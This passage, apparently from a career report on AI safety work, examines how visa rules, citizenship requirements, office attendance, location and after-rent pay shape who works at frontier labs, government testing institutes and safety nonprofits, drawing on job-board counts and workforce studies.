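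A work visa doesn't necessarily help. An engineer on an H-1B at Google can work only for Google, so they couldn't join the Anthropic fellowship without another status. A spouse with an open work permit could join. New graduates have the best chance in their first 12 months of OPT, because a stipend programme may not meet the employer requirements for the 24-month extension. Doctoral students can try to use CPT if their university agrees that the fellowship is part of their degree.

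MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, gives participants a stipend and doesn't treat them as ordinary employees, but this doesn't entitle them to come as tourists. US rules let business visitors attend seminars or do independent research, but generally don't let them receive pay from a US source for their work. Participants should get written advice from the programme on which visa to use and how to describe the stipend, because a mistake at the border could cause problems with every later visa application.

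Horizon places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on technology policy, so non-citizen fellows face the same rules as the host's other recruits. A foreigner on OPT should ask for a think tank placement from the start and check that it would end before their OPT does.

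## How much does living outside San Francisco, London or Washington matter?

Living outside these cities matters a lot for jobs at frontier labs and government testing centres, which want staff in an office at least part of the week. It matters less at nonprofits, many of which hire remotely. Where candidates live when they apply makes little difference if they are free to move, but those who can't move have perhaps a fifth of the vacancies to choose from, even if they are US or UK citizens.

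### Where the vacancies are

80,000 Hours keeps a directory of employers with the regions where each one hires. On 11 November 2026 it had 45 employers under AI safety and policy, leaving out two entries that only collect fellowships and international posts. An employer can count in several rows:

| Region | Employers, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| US West Coast | 22 |
| US East Coast | 15 |
| UK | 11 |
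| Rest of Europe | 6 |
| Remote, worldwide | 16 |

None of the 45 employers had a label for Asia, Africa or Latin America. Most of the remote employers also have a home region. The exceptions are Apart Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum.

The directory showed 248 open jobs at these employers, with no figure for many of the smaller employers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 of the jobs. Employers that hire remotely worldwide had 52, about a fifth of the total, though some of those jobs were probably in an office.

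*Effective altruism jobs*, a public job board that covers many causes, is a better source for individual cities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people have come into AI safety through it. The table below covers the 25 newest safety jobs on the board in May 2026. It includes jobs at organisations that work mainly on AI safety and safety posts at labs and universities, but leaves out listings without a named employer.

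| Where the person could work | Jobs |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area only | 6 |
| London only | 5 |
| Washington only | 1 |
| London or San Francisco | 1 |
| Cambridge (UK), Copenhagen or Prague | 5 |
| Remote, but only within the US or Europe | 3 |
| Remote, with no stated limit on country | 4 |

Just over half of the jobs were in the three big centres. The sample is small, and classifying borderline employers differently would change the counts by a few jobs. An English-language job board run for effective altruists will also miss most safety jobs in Beijing or Seoul.

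Jobs were more concentrated in an older count. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, an undated forum discussion, lists 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy jobs on the 80,000 Hours board as being in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 elsewhere or remote. Jobs may have spread out since then, or the two boards may attract different employers.

Not every job at an employer labelled remote is remote. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is labelled remote, but both of its jobs in the May count were in London. CivAI, which builds demonstrations of what AI can do, is also labelled remote but was looking for an engineer in Berkeley.

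### The people are more spread out than the jobs

The best evidence on where potential applicants live is Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, a survey of effective altruists. About 6.7% of respondents lived in London, 5.7% in the Bay Area and 3.8% in Washington. Together, these three places had only 16% of respondents but half the jobs in the May count. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, roughly half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

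These figures describe effective altruists rather than the AI safety workforce. Respondents chose to take part, so a local organiser can raise a city's share by persuading members to fill in the survey. Many respondents work on global health or animal welfare and have no interest in an AI job. The survey also leaves out people who came to AI safety through a computer science department and have never called themselves effective altruists, so it probably undercounts China and India most.

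### How many days in the office?

| Employer | Location | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Washington or San Francisco | In person |
| AISI | London, Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford | Hybrid, with occasional remote work abroad |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, New York, London and other offices | At least 25% of the time, and more for some jobs |
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | San Francisco | Three days a week |

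CAISSI allows other arrangements for "some forms of engagement", which probably means outside collaborators and not employees.

AISI is unusually good for people who live outside London. An engineer in Cardiff could join without moving, though they may want to ask where the rest of the team works. Some AISI vacancies, such as one for a workplace technology engineer, list only London.

Anthropic's minimum of 25% of working time in the office comes to a day and a quarter in a normal week. If a manager let a researcher save up those days, the researcher could live in Edinburgh and spend one week a month in the London office. Candidates should get that agreed before they accept, because a role can require more than 25%. For a legal job in London, Anthropic wanted people in the office at least three days a week, though it was willing to be flexible for an interim period.

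OpenAI's three days rule out living in another city for almost everyone.

### Which foreign offices do safety research?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both hire safety researchers in London. In June 2026 Anthropic was also recruiting there for its alignment team, to work on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) and to stress-test the company's own safety methods. The 25% rule applied to that job too.

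A lab's office in another country may be of little use to a safety researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have offices in Tokyo mainly to sell to and support customers in Japan. Someone there could work for a frontier lab without moving, but probably not on alignment. Filtering a lab's careers page by city is a quick way to check whether an office has research openings.

### Why do employers stay in the same cities?

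The usual reasons are security, conversation and access to officials. Each one justifies some office jobs, but not all of them.

Security matters most for people who test models before release. AISI's researchers get early access to several frontier models, and an employer can protect an unreleased model more easily if people use it in a guarded building on managed computers. But Anthropic lets many of its staff work mostly away from the office, so security can't fully explain why employers require people to work on site. A lot of safety research doesn't need unreleased models. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and more than 80% of those in earlier groups produced papers. Palisade Research, which studies how AI can hack, hires remotely worldwide.

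The value of conversation is harder to measure. Anthropic describes its researchers as one team that works on a few large projects and discusses research often. That kind of work suffers when half the team is in a distant time zone. Time zones matter even more during a model launch, because the program manager has to settle problems between several teams within hours. Epoch AI manages without a central office, but it collects data and makes forecasts, which people can more easily do separately.

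Survey respondents in the main centres are also more involved in their community. About half of those in London and Washington put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with a quarter of those outside the US, the UK and Europe. The survey doesn't show whether living near other people in the field makes someone more committed or whether committed people are more likely to move there.

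Some remote employers care about location too. *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate* advertises a remote job with a strong preference for candidates in the UK, on the US East Coast or in the Bay Area. The associate would also travel four to eight times a year for events and team retreats. A candidate in Lagos could do the daily work but might not get visas for the trips.

In policy jobs, how much location matters depends on the work. Someone who briefs Senate staff needs to be in Washington, because meetings can come up with a few hours' notice. Writing about liability law can be done from Lisbon, and the Institute for Law & AI hires remotely.

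Another, less principled reason is that employers go where experienced staff and funders already live. A startup in San Francisco can hire an engineer from OpenAI without asking them to move, and the engineer knows there will be other jobs nearby if the startup fails. The wider AI industry is concentrated too. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that nearly a quarter of American job adverts in generative AI in the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area, and more than 60% were in ten metropolitan areas.

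That last reason is unrelated to whether a person in Denver or Nairobi could do the job. A good candidate therefore has some chance of negotiating location if the job doesn't involve unreleased models or regular meetings with officials, especially at a nonprofit that already has remote staff.

### What is left after rent?

In a 2025 advert for a writing and research job, 80,000 Hours said the starting salary would probably be at least £91,196 in the UK or $130,961 in the US. The table estimates what a single person on these salaries would have left after tax and rent in three cities. The estimates assume monthly rents of $3,800, £1,800 and £900 for a one-bedroom flat, an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound and 2026 tax rates. They exclude pensions and health insurance.

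| Per year | San Francisco | London | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $131,000 | £91,200 | £91,200 |
| After tax | $91,100 | £63,500 | £63,500 |
| Rent | $45,600 | £21,600 | £10,800 |
| Left over | $45,500 | £41,900 ($55,700) | £52,700 ($70,000) |

The San Francisco salary is the highest of the three but leaves the least money. A couple with children would need a bigger flat, so the gap would probably grow.

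Lab pay changes the result. On the $350,000 minimum in Anthropic's alignment notice, the same person in San Francisco would have about $168,000 left. The job board listed the London alignment job at 260,000 to 370,000 a year without giving a currency. If those figures are in pounds, the bottom of the range would leave about £128,000, or $170,000. Someone with offers from the same lab in both cities has no strong financial reason to prefer San Francisco, at least before counting shares.

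A cheap city doesn't help if the salary is low too. In August 2026 the *Opportunities Board*, another effective altruism jobs site, listed a research post on safe AI systems at the University of York, paying £37,694 to £56,535. The bottom of that range is less than half of the British salary in the table.

Employers often pay remote staff less if they live in cheaper places. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that paying people less for the same work in a cheaper area can create strange incentives, such as rewarding people for moving somewhere expensive. But the commenter also thought that employers who value in-person work should pay extra for it, and that remote staff should accept less. Lower pay for remote staff seems fair when being in the office makes someone more useful, but it is harder to defend when an employer has no office and pays someone in Kenya less than someone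 in California.

### Why citizens don't move either

An American in Ohio needs no visa to work in San Francisco but may still be unable to move there. Their partner might be a nurse or teacher who needs a new state licence, or own a business that depends on local customers. If the partner earns $80,000 and takes a year to find work, the move costs the household more than most relocation packages would cover.

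Caring for family is often a firmer limit. Someone who looks after a parent with dementia can't do it from another city, and someone who shares custody of a child may need the other parent's consent or a court's permission to move away with the child. A grandparent who collects the children from school every day also saves a family a lot of money in a city where childcare is expensive.

Foreigners who move for a job also face visa limits on their families. American and British work visas generally let workers bring a partner and children, but not parents. The partner of an H-1B worker usually can't take a job in the US until the worker's green card application is well advanced, so a couple with two careers may have to live on one salary for years. A British Skilled Worker's partner can normally work straight away, which is a good reason for such a couple to prefer London.

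### Working from somewhere else

People who stay in the US or the UK have the most options. In August, RAND was advertising research residencies that people could do from anywhere in the US, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wanted a data scientist for AI safety in Richland or Seattle.

For people who live elsewhere, remote nonprofits are the most obvious place to start, but time zones narrow the choice. In May 80,000 Hours advertised two remote jobs for people whose hours were compatible with the US West Coast. When it is 9 a.m. in San Francisco in December, it is 2 p.m. in São Paulo, 8 p.m. in Nairobi and 10:30 p.m. in Bengaluru. Someone in São Paulo can share half a working day with a Californian team, while someone in Nairobi fits much better with a London team.

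A grant also lets researchers work in their own country without an American visa. Coefficient Giving is one of the larger grantmakers in the field. Grants tend to be short, though, and don't come with sick pay, colleagues or a manager who notices when a project is going wrong. Applicants would do well to include computing costs in the budget and check the local rules on foreign money. In India, for example, a nonprofit needs government approval to accept foreign donations.

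Local groups can partly make up for a lack of nearby colleagues. About a fifth of American respondents to the effective altruism survey belonged to a local group, compared with 40% to 80% in many other countries. Some of that difference may come from group leaders in small countries urging all their members to respond. Apart Research similarly brings together researchers from different countries online.

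Asia has the most institutions working on AI safety outside the US and Europe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists contributors from the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, Shanghai AI Lab, India's IT ministry, AI Safety Asia and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. A researcher in Seoul or Singapore can therefore take part in international work without an American or British employer, though the list doesn't show whether any of these organisations are hiring.

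**Africa** has far fewer AI safety employers. In August 2025 Kenya was the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes, and the only member without its own institute, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). The paper proposes a continental institute that would secure enough computing power to test frontier models. Until a similar institute exists, an engineer in Nairobi who wants to do evaluations will probably need a foreign employer or a grant. Someone with a policy background could do more locally, for instance by advising the officials who represent Kenya in the network.

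In January 2026, lamparita asked in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* whether Latin Americans would have to migrate to the US to make a big difference, since so many of the influential jobs require American citizenship.

Someone who wants to influence how labs train their models probably needs to live in one of these cities, or at least work for an organisation the labs listen to. Brazil and Mexico can't inspect a model in San Francisco, but national governments decide how companies may use AI in their countries' hospitals, banks and elections. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, and a Brazilian who understands both the technology and the country's politics could do more on a law like that than as a foreign analyst in Washington. They would also face much less competition. But few Latin American employers pay anyone to do this work full-time, so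 it may have to start as part of a job in a ministry, university or law firm.

### When a visa blocks a short visit

People who work remotely need to travel occasionally, because a week at a conference can lead to a co-author or a job offer. A visitor visa is usually enough. The US B-1 covers conferences and business meetings, and a British visitor visa covers much the same. Neither lets the visitor do ordinary work for an employer in the country, so a remote worker for a London nonprofit can attend its planning meetings but shouldn't spend the rest of the month working in its office.

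Visa refusals can be very common. Partnership on AI's *Visa Laws, Policies and Practices* (2019) reports that Canada refused or delayed visas for more than half of the African invitees to the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference held in Montreal in 2018. Officials most often said that applicants might not go home afterwards, or that their letters of recommendation were fraudulent, though officials hadn't checked with the organisers. Some researchers from the Middle East may not have tried to attend American conferences because they expected a refusal.

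Those events happened eight years ago, but the problem remains. An applicant for a visitor visa has to convince an official that they will leave, and a 24-year-old student with no property, spouse or permanent job has little evidence of that. American rules have also become stricter for some nationalities. The partial travel ban on Nigerians in force in January 2026 covered ordinary visitor visas, so a Nigerian could in principle get an H-1B to work in San Francisco but not a visa to attend a three-day conference there.

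Conference organisers can avoid many visa problems by meeting in another country. After the Montreal refusals, another major conference, ICLR, chose Ethiopia for 2020, although the pandemic then forced it online. It has since met in Rwanda, Singapore and Brazil. For conferences in countries with strict visa rules, Partnership on AI recommends that organisers send the government details of the event well in advance, including the number of invited participants and a copy of the invitation letter. Applicants can improve their chances by describing their research in words a consular officer will understand and by applying as soon as they have an invitation.

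## How do these rules change who works in each sector?

The effect is clearest in the US government, where the citizens-only rule means CAISI has no non-citizens on its staff. In the private sector, visa rules don't seem to keep foreigners with American doctorates out of large AI companies, but do seem to make them less likely to join startups. Nearly all the evidence is about AI researchers in general, so applying it to safety staff involves some guesswork.

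### Four ways to count a foreigner

Imagine a researcher born in Shanghai who grew up in Toronto as a Canadian citizen, took a first degree at Berkeley and now works for Google DeepMind in London. Their nationality depends on what a dataset records:

| Measure | The researcher counts as |
|---|---|
| Citizenship | Canadian |
| Country of birth | Chinese |
| Country of first degree | American |
| Employer's location | British |

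Hiring and immigration rules depend mainly on citizenship and country of birth. Most datasets use other details instead, because anyone can find those on a CV or a published paper.

The country of someone's first degree is a reasonable but imprecise guide to where they come from. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it could misclassify up to 20% of AI researchers. In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) checked their own classification against survey answers and found that it had correctly labelled 98% of the natives but only 81% of the immigrants. The measure also ignores naturalisation. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years, and could therefore apply to CAISSI.

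Small differences in method also change the results. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) reports that 57% of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference took their first degree in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a count by The Economist in which half of the researchers presenting at the same conference began their careers in China.

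The gap between where AI researchers come from and where they work is much larger. In a survey of AI researchers reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 49% came from Asia, 33% from Europe and 15% from North America. In a different sample, surveyed by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The samples aren't directly comparable, but a field can look more Asian when measured by origin and more Western when measured by workplace.

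The best-known count of safety research uses workplaces. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022:

| Authors' country or region | All safety articles | Most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 58% |
| China | 12% | 20% |
| Europe | 19% | 15% |

ETO's database determines authors' countries from the institutions they list, although ETO refers to author nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American share. It also counts work on gender bias and explainable machine learning as safety research, and it omits unpublished research and articles without an English title or abstract. The data end before the US and UK set up their testing institutes, so they are of little use for describing the current workforce.

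### What is known about each sector

**Universities.** Non-citizens earn about half of new American doctorates in AI. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) puts their share at nearly half, while Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, says they earn the majority. The share depends partly on which subjects count as AI.

**Companies.** Fry and Glennon followed 1,757 people who finished an AI doctorate at one of 20 leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had a foreign first degree. The "Asia" column below covers lower- and middle-income Asian countries, and 96% of the people in it came from India or China:

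| First job after the doctorate | First degree in the US | First degree in Asia | Other foreign first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company | 51% | 70% | 58% |
| A top AI employer | 26% | 51% | 38% |
| A university | 43% | 29% | 38% |

These percentages imply that foreigners made up 52% of the graduates, about 66% of those who joined a top AI employer and about 46% of those who stayed in academia. The list of top employers includes Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, and the study doesn't separate safety jobs from the rest. Similarly, the 11 leading AI scientists Meta hired when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants.

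**Governments.** About 98% of the people in that study worked in industry or academia, which leaves too few in government or nonprofits to analyse. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looked at 100 leading researchers who had a Chinese first degree and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Of these, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or postdocs, so none had joined the government. But Sheehan and Zhuang didn't follow a comparable group of Americans, and few American researchers of that standing join the government either.

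CAISI's citizens-only rule lets it hire naturalised citizens, so the foreign-born share of its staff could be well above zero. AISI's rules let most foreigners apply for technical roles, but finding out how many work there would require staff records.

**Nonprofits.** These studies contain very little about safety nonprofits, many of which are so small that one new hire changes the foreign share of staff by several percentage points. Cohort data from training programmes such as MATS would be more useful than another count of conference authors, because everyone in those cohorts has already chosen to work on safety. The data would need to include citizenship and follow people into their first permanent job.

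### How much difference can a hiring barrier make?

A simple model helps to show which barriers matter most. Suppose that a share *f* of qualified candidates is foreign, and that each foreigner is *d* times as likely as a citizen to be hired. The foreign share of staff is then:

*fd* / (*fd* + 1 − *f*)

For example, take 100 candidates, of whom 60 are foreign, so *f* is 0.6. If an employer would hire one citizen in ten, it hires four of the 40 citizens. If *d* is 0.5, it hires one foreigner in twenty, which makes three. Three of its seven new staff are foreign, or 43%. Other values of *d* give these results:

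| *d* | What it could represent | Foreign share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A citizens-only rule | 0% |
| 0.5 | An employer that sponsors reluctantly | 43% |
| 0.9 | An employer that sponsors almost anyone | 57% |
| 1 | No barrier | 60% |

These numbers don't describe any real employer, but they show that moderate barriers change the makeup of a workforce less than one might expect. To halve the foreign share from 60% to 30%, *d* would have to fall to about 0.29, making a citizen three and a half times as likely as a foreign candidate to get the job. The foreign share of a workforce can therefore be only slightly below the foreign share of candidates even when a barrier turns many people away.

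The model can also estimate *d* from real data. Fry and Glennon's figures give a *d* of about 1.7 for top AI employers and 0.76 for universities. A value above 1 means that foreigners were more likely than Americans to take those jobs. But *d* combines every reason the two groups end up in different jobs, including their preferences, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that visa rules helped foreigners compete with Americans.

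Rules can also reduce *f* by stopping people before they become candidates. If visa refusals and fees kept half of the 60 foreigners from studying in the US, an employer with no barrier of its own would have a foreign share of 43%. If that employer also had a *d* of 0.5, the share would drop to 27%. A study of people who graduated in the US would not include those who were kept from studying there, so it couldn't measure that loss.

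This loss appears to be growing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69% of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Carnegie cites better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules as likely reasons, but doesn't separate their effects. A Hoover Institution and Stanford study found that some of China's frontier-model researchers had never trained, worked or published abroad, according to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026). Easier American visas might not have attracted these researchers.

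### Do visas explain the pattern?

The most convincing evidence that visas affect where people work comes from startups. *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups* (Roach and Skrentny, 2019) surveyed 2,324 people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the US, first as students and again after they had found work. Among those whose first job was in industrial research, 15.8% of Americans and 6.8% of foreigners worked at a startup.

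The foreigners were just as likely to apply to startups and to get offers, but once they had an offer, they were 56% less likely to work at a startup. Differences in visa sponsorship explained part of the gap, while attitudes to risk, a desire for higher pay and a preference for established firms did not. Foreigners who started at an established firm and later got a green card were more likely to move to a startup than to another established firm.

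That last result is hard to explain without visas. A green card frees someone from needing a sponsor but doesn't change their native language, university or old classmates. However, people may take more risks as they gain savings and experience, so the result doesn't prove that visas are the cause.

The University of Maryland describes a study with a similar result for founders. Graduates on temporary visas were less likely to start a company when they graduated than those in a comparison group, which included immigrants who already had permanent residence or citizenship.

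Visa rules push people both toward and away from universities. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, cites research showing that longer visa backlogs lead more foreign scientists to settle for cap-exempt jobs in academia. Yet in Fry and Glennon's data, foreigners were less likely than Americans to choose academia. One student told them that a postdoc was "much riskier" for someone from abroad, because it could use up the time on OPT. Both findings can be true, since backlogs may push some foreigners into universities even if foreigners as a group still prefer companies.

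Many safety nonprofits are as small as startups but are cap-exempt, as universities are. A nonprofit that has learned to file petitions may therefore have a higher *d* than a startup of the same size.

### Pay, networks and other explanations

Pay explains why so many researchers choose labs, but it can explain a difference between Americans and foreigners only if foreigners care more about pay or have fewer well-paid alternatives. There is some evidence that the two groups have different goals, since the immigrants in Fry and Glennon's study reported stronger interest in industry careers even before they started their doctorates.

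Networks probably affect who works at frontier labs as much as visas do. Foreign doctoral students were more likely than American ones to have an immigrant supervisor (53% against 33%). A supervisor from the applicant's own country can judge grades from a university that other faculty may not know, and may already know the applicant's professors. Supervisors with industry contacts help students find internships, which let companies see their work before making an offer. At top AI companies, graduates from India and China were much more likely than others to have got in through an internship.

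Those networks involve few institutions. Electronic Specifier's *Location rather than prestige driving big tech hiring* reports that a few universities, including Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, account for a large share of the alumni at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces many of the labs' early researchers to one team, Google Brain, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. A talented student in Nairobi who has never met anyone from these places is at a disadvantage even with an American passport.

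**Where employers started** has a similar effect. Kraus notes that about 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, so a lab that opened there and hired only locally would still have a very international staff. Founders may make a difference too. Kraus cites an IFP analysis in which 60% of the American companies on a Forbes list of promising AI startups had at least one immigrant co-founder.

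Language is probably a bigger obstacle in policy work than in engineering, because a think tank analyst's main product is persuasive writing in English. It also affects who leaves home. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Chinese researchers can now do frontier work without moving abroad and working in a second language.

China's experience suggests that easier entry isn't enough to attract foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants over the past two years. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment counted 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the US for each one of American origin working in China, down from 46 in 2022. An American who moves to Beijing still faces a new language, fewer contacts and a very different political system.

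Self-selection is the explanation that matters most for safety. Only 3% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their single biggest worry about AI, and 4% named alignment and control. People who apply for safety jobs are thus an unusual minority of AI researchers, and their nationalities may differ considerably from those of the wider field.

ETO found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research overall. American hiring rules can't be the main reason, because ETO counted authors by workplace and most of these authors were in China. Funding, interest and the choice to publish in Chinese are more plausible reasons. The effective altruism movement, whose members live mostly in rich countries, may further skew the pool of safety researchers toward those countries.

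### What researchers said in 2019

Zwetsloot and colleagues asked researchers directly why they would move, which makes their survey useful history. In September and October 2019, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 replied.

Among those living outside the United States, 58% saw at least a 25% chance of moving there within three years. The share was 35% for the UK, 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France. Among people with a Chinese first degree, 53% said the same of China, a much higher share than among everyone else.

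Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked:

| What would matter in a decision to move | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Friends, family or other relationships | 60% |
| Ease of immigration at the destination | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

Immigration came last among the reasons, but this understates its importance for the people it affects, because citizens living at home have no immigration difficulties to report. Among researchers in the US whose first degree suggested they were foreign, 40% chose immigration, compared with 21% in the UK and 14% in Switzerland. Of all respondents in the US, 69% considered visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there.

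Immigration difficulties don't necessarily make people leave the US. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for immigration routes designed for AI scientists, cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the US reported significant immigration difficulties. Yet more than 90% of the graduates in Fry and Glennon's study stayed in the country after their doctorates. Those who do leave often have other reasons. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a survey of AI graduates who left, in which 58% named job opportunities elsewhere, 57% family and friends, and 33% the US immigration system.

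The 2019 answers are a poor guide to what researchers would say now because they predate ChatGPT, the travel bans of 2025 and 2026, and the proposed six-figure fees. They also describe intentions rather than actual moves, and a 25% chance of moving is a low threshold.

### Does the government's loss become the labs' gain?

Citizens-only rules push few foreigners into the labs because the government employs so few people in AI safety. Suppose that foreigners hold 60 of every 100 AI safety jobs in the US and that two of the 100 jobs are in government. If only citizens can hold those two jobs, all 60 foreigners work in the other 98, and the foreign share outside government rises from 60% to 61%. Even if the government had ten of the jobs, the share elsewhere would reach only 67%.

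The push towards large companies and away from startups probably affects more people. It matters for safety because small evaluation companies can criticise a lab more freely than the lab's own staff can, and foreigners find it harder to join or start these companies.

Employing many non-citizens exposes the labs to a different risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two newest models covered the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). If half of the people testing a model for dangerous behaviour are non-citizens, an order like that immediately removes half of them from the work, unless the company takes the model offline for everyone, as Anthropic did.

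Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. The order was aimed at such users, but it also covered a Canadian alignment researcher in San Francisco. Labs can't count on much warning, so they would be wise to make sure that US citizens could keep each important safety test running.

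### Who understands other countries?

A government that excludes non-citizens also has fewer staff who know from experience how other countries work. Someone who spent five years at a Chinese university or an Indian ministry may know things that are hard to learn from translated documents, such as which official makes the decisions or whether a published safety policy has any staff assigned to carry it out.

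The US has many such people, but they work outside CAISI. In the 2019 NeurIPS data, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 27% of researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, 11% from India and 11% from Europe. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a study by the research company alphaXiv, which found that American and Chinese researchers publish together more often than those of any other two countries. CAISI can consult these people as outsiders, but they will rarely see its confidential results.

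Naturalised Americans can provide some of the China expertise the government lacks, but only after waiting years for citizenship. The people with the most recent knowledge of China therefore usually have to wait the longest before the government can hire them to work on it.

American institutions may also be drawing on fewer countries than they used to. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 58% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 75% in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment found that the share with Chinese first degrees rose by another four percentage points by 2025, and that a smaller share of Indian researchers worked in the US than before.

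### What do governments gain by hiring abroad?

Open hiring gives AISI more candidates to choose from. Only 11% of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in the UK, and some of them were presumably foreign. A British-only rule would have excluded roughly nine-tenths of the field, so Britain has more to gain from open hiring than the United States does.

A country also gains researchers from other countries' restrictions, but only if it can offer interesting work. In the 2019 survey, professional opportunities mattered to almost twice as many people as ease of immigration. AISI can compete because it gives researchers early access to frontier models. A new institute that offers quick visas but has no models to test would probably struggle to recruit, as China has despite its much larger research sector.

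The US can still benefit from the work of researchers it can't hire if Britain hires them. For example, an Indian researcher whom CAISI can't hire may find a dangerous flaw in an American model while working at AISI, and the developer can fix it for users everywhere. The US loses more when the finding depends on classified American intelligence or when its own officials need an expert on site, because even a good evaluation from London is then only a partial substitute.

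### Should national institutes employ nationals?

Some people think that a national institute should be staffed by nationals even if foreigners would do the work slightly better. Besides raising loyalty and secrecy, they can argue that the institute is supposed to give the country its own expertise, which it can still use if alliances change or foreign staff go home. An institute that can always recruit abroad also has less reason to train people at home. And its staff represent their country's interests when they negotiate testing standards with other governments, so it seems odd to give that job to a foreign citizen.

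Some people make a similar argument about the labour market as a whole. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) describes Trump supporters who want the US to train American workers and put them ahead of foreign ones. Kraus, who favours more immigration, accepts a trade-off between leading in AI and increasing the share of AI jobs that Americans hold.

The point about negotiators is a good one, and Britain partly follows it by applying its nationality rule to AISI's non-technical roles. The worry about foreigners going home is weaker, since 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked were still at American institutions after six years. Citizens leave too, often for a lab that pays several times as much. A government can also train its own citizens while recruiting foreigners. In 2024 the National Science Board, which advises the White House and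 Congress, called for more investment in American students and described foreign-born talent as key to the country's strength.

How much a citizens-only rule harms hiring depends on the vacancy. If 60% of qualified candidates are foreign and talent is unrelated to nationality, the rule excludes the best candidate in 60% of searches and all of the best three in about 22%. For a software engineering job with 200 good applicants, the fourth-best is nearly as good as the first, so the rule does little harm. If only five people in the world know how to run a particular test, the rule could leave CAISI without anyone who can run it.
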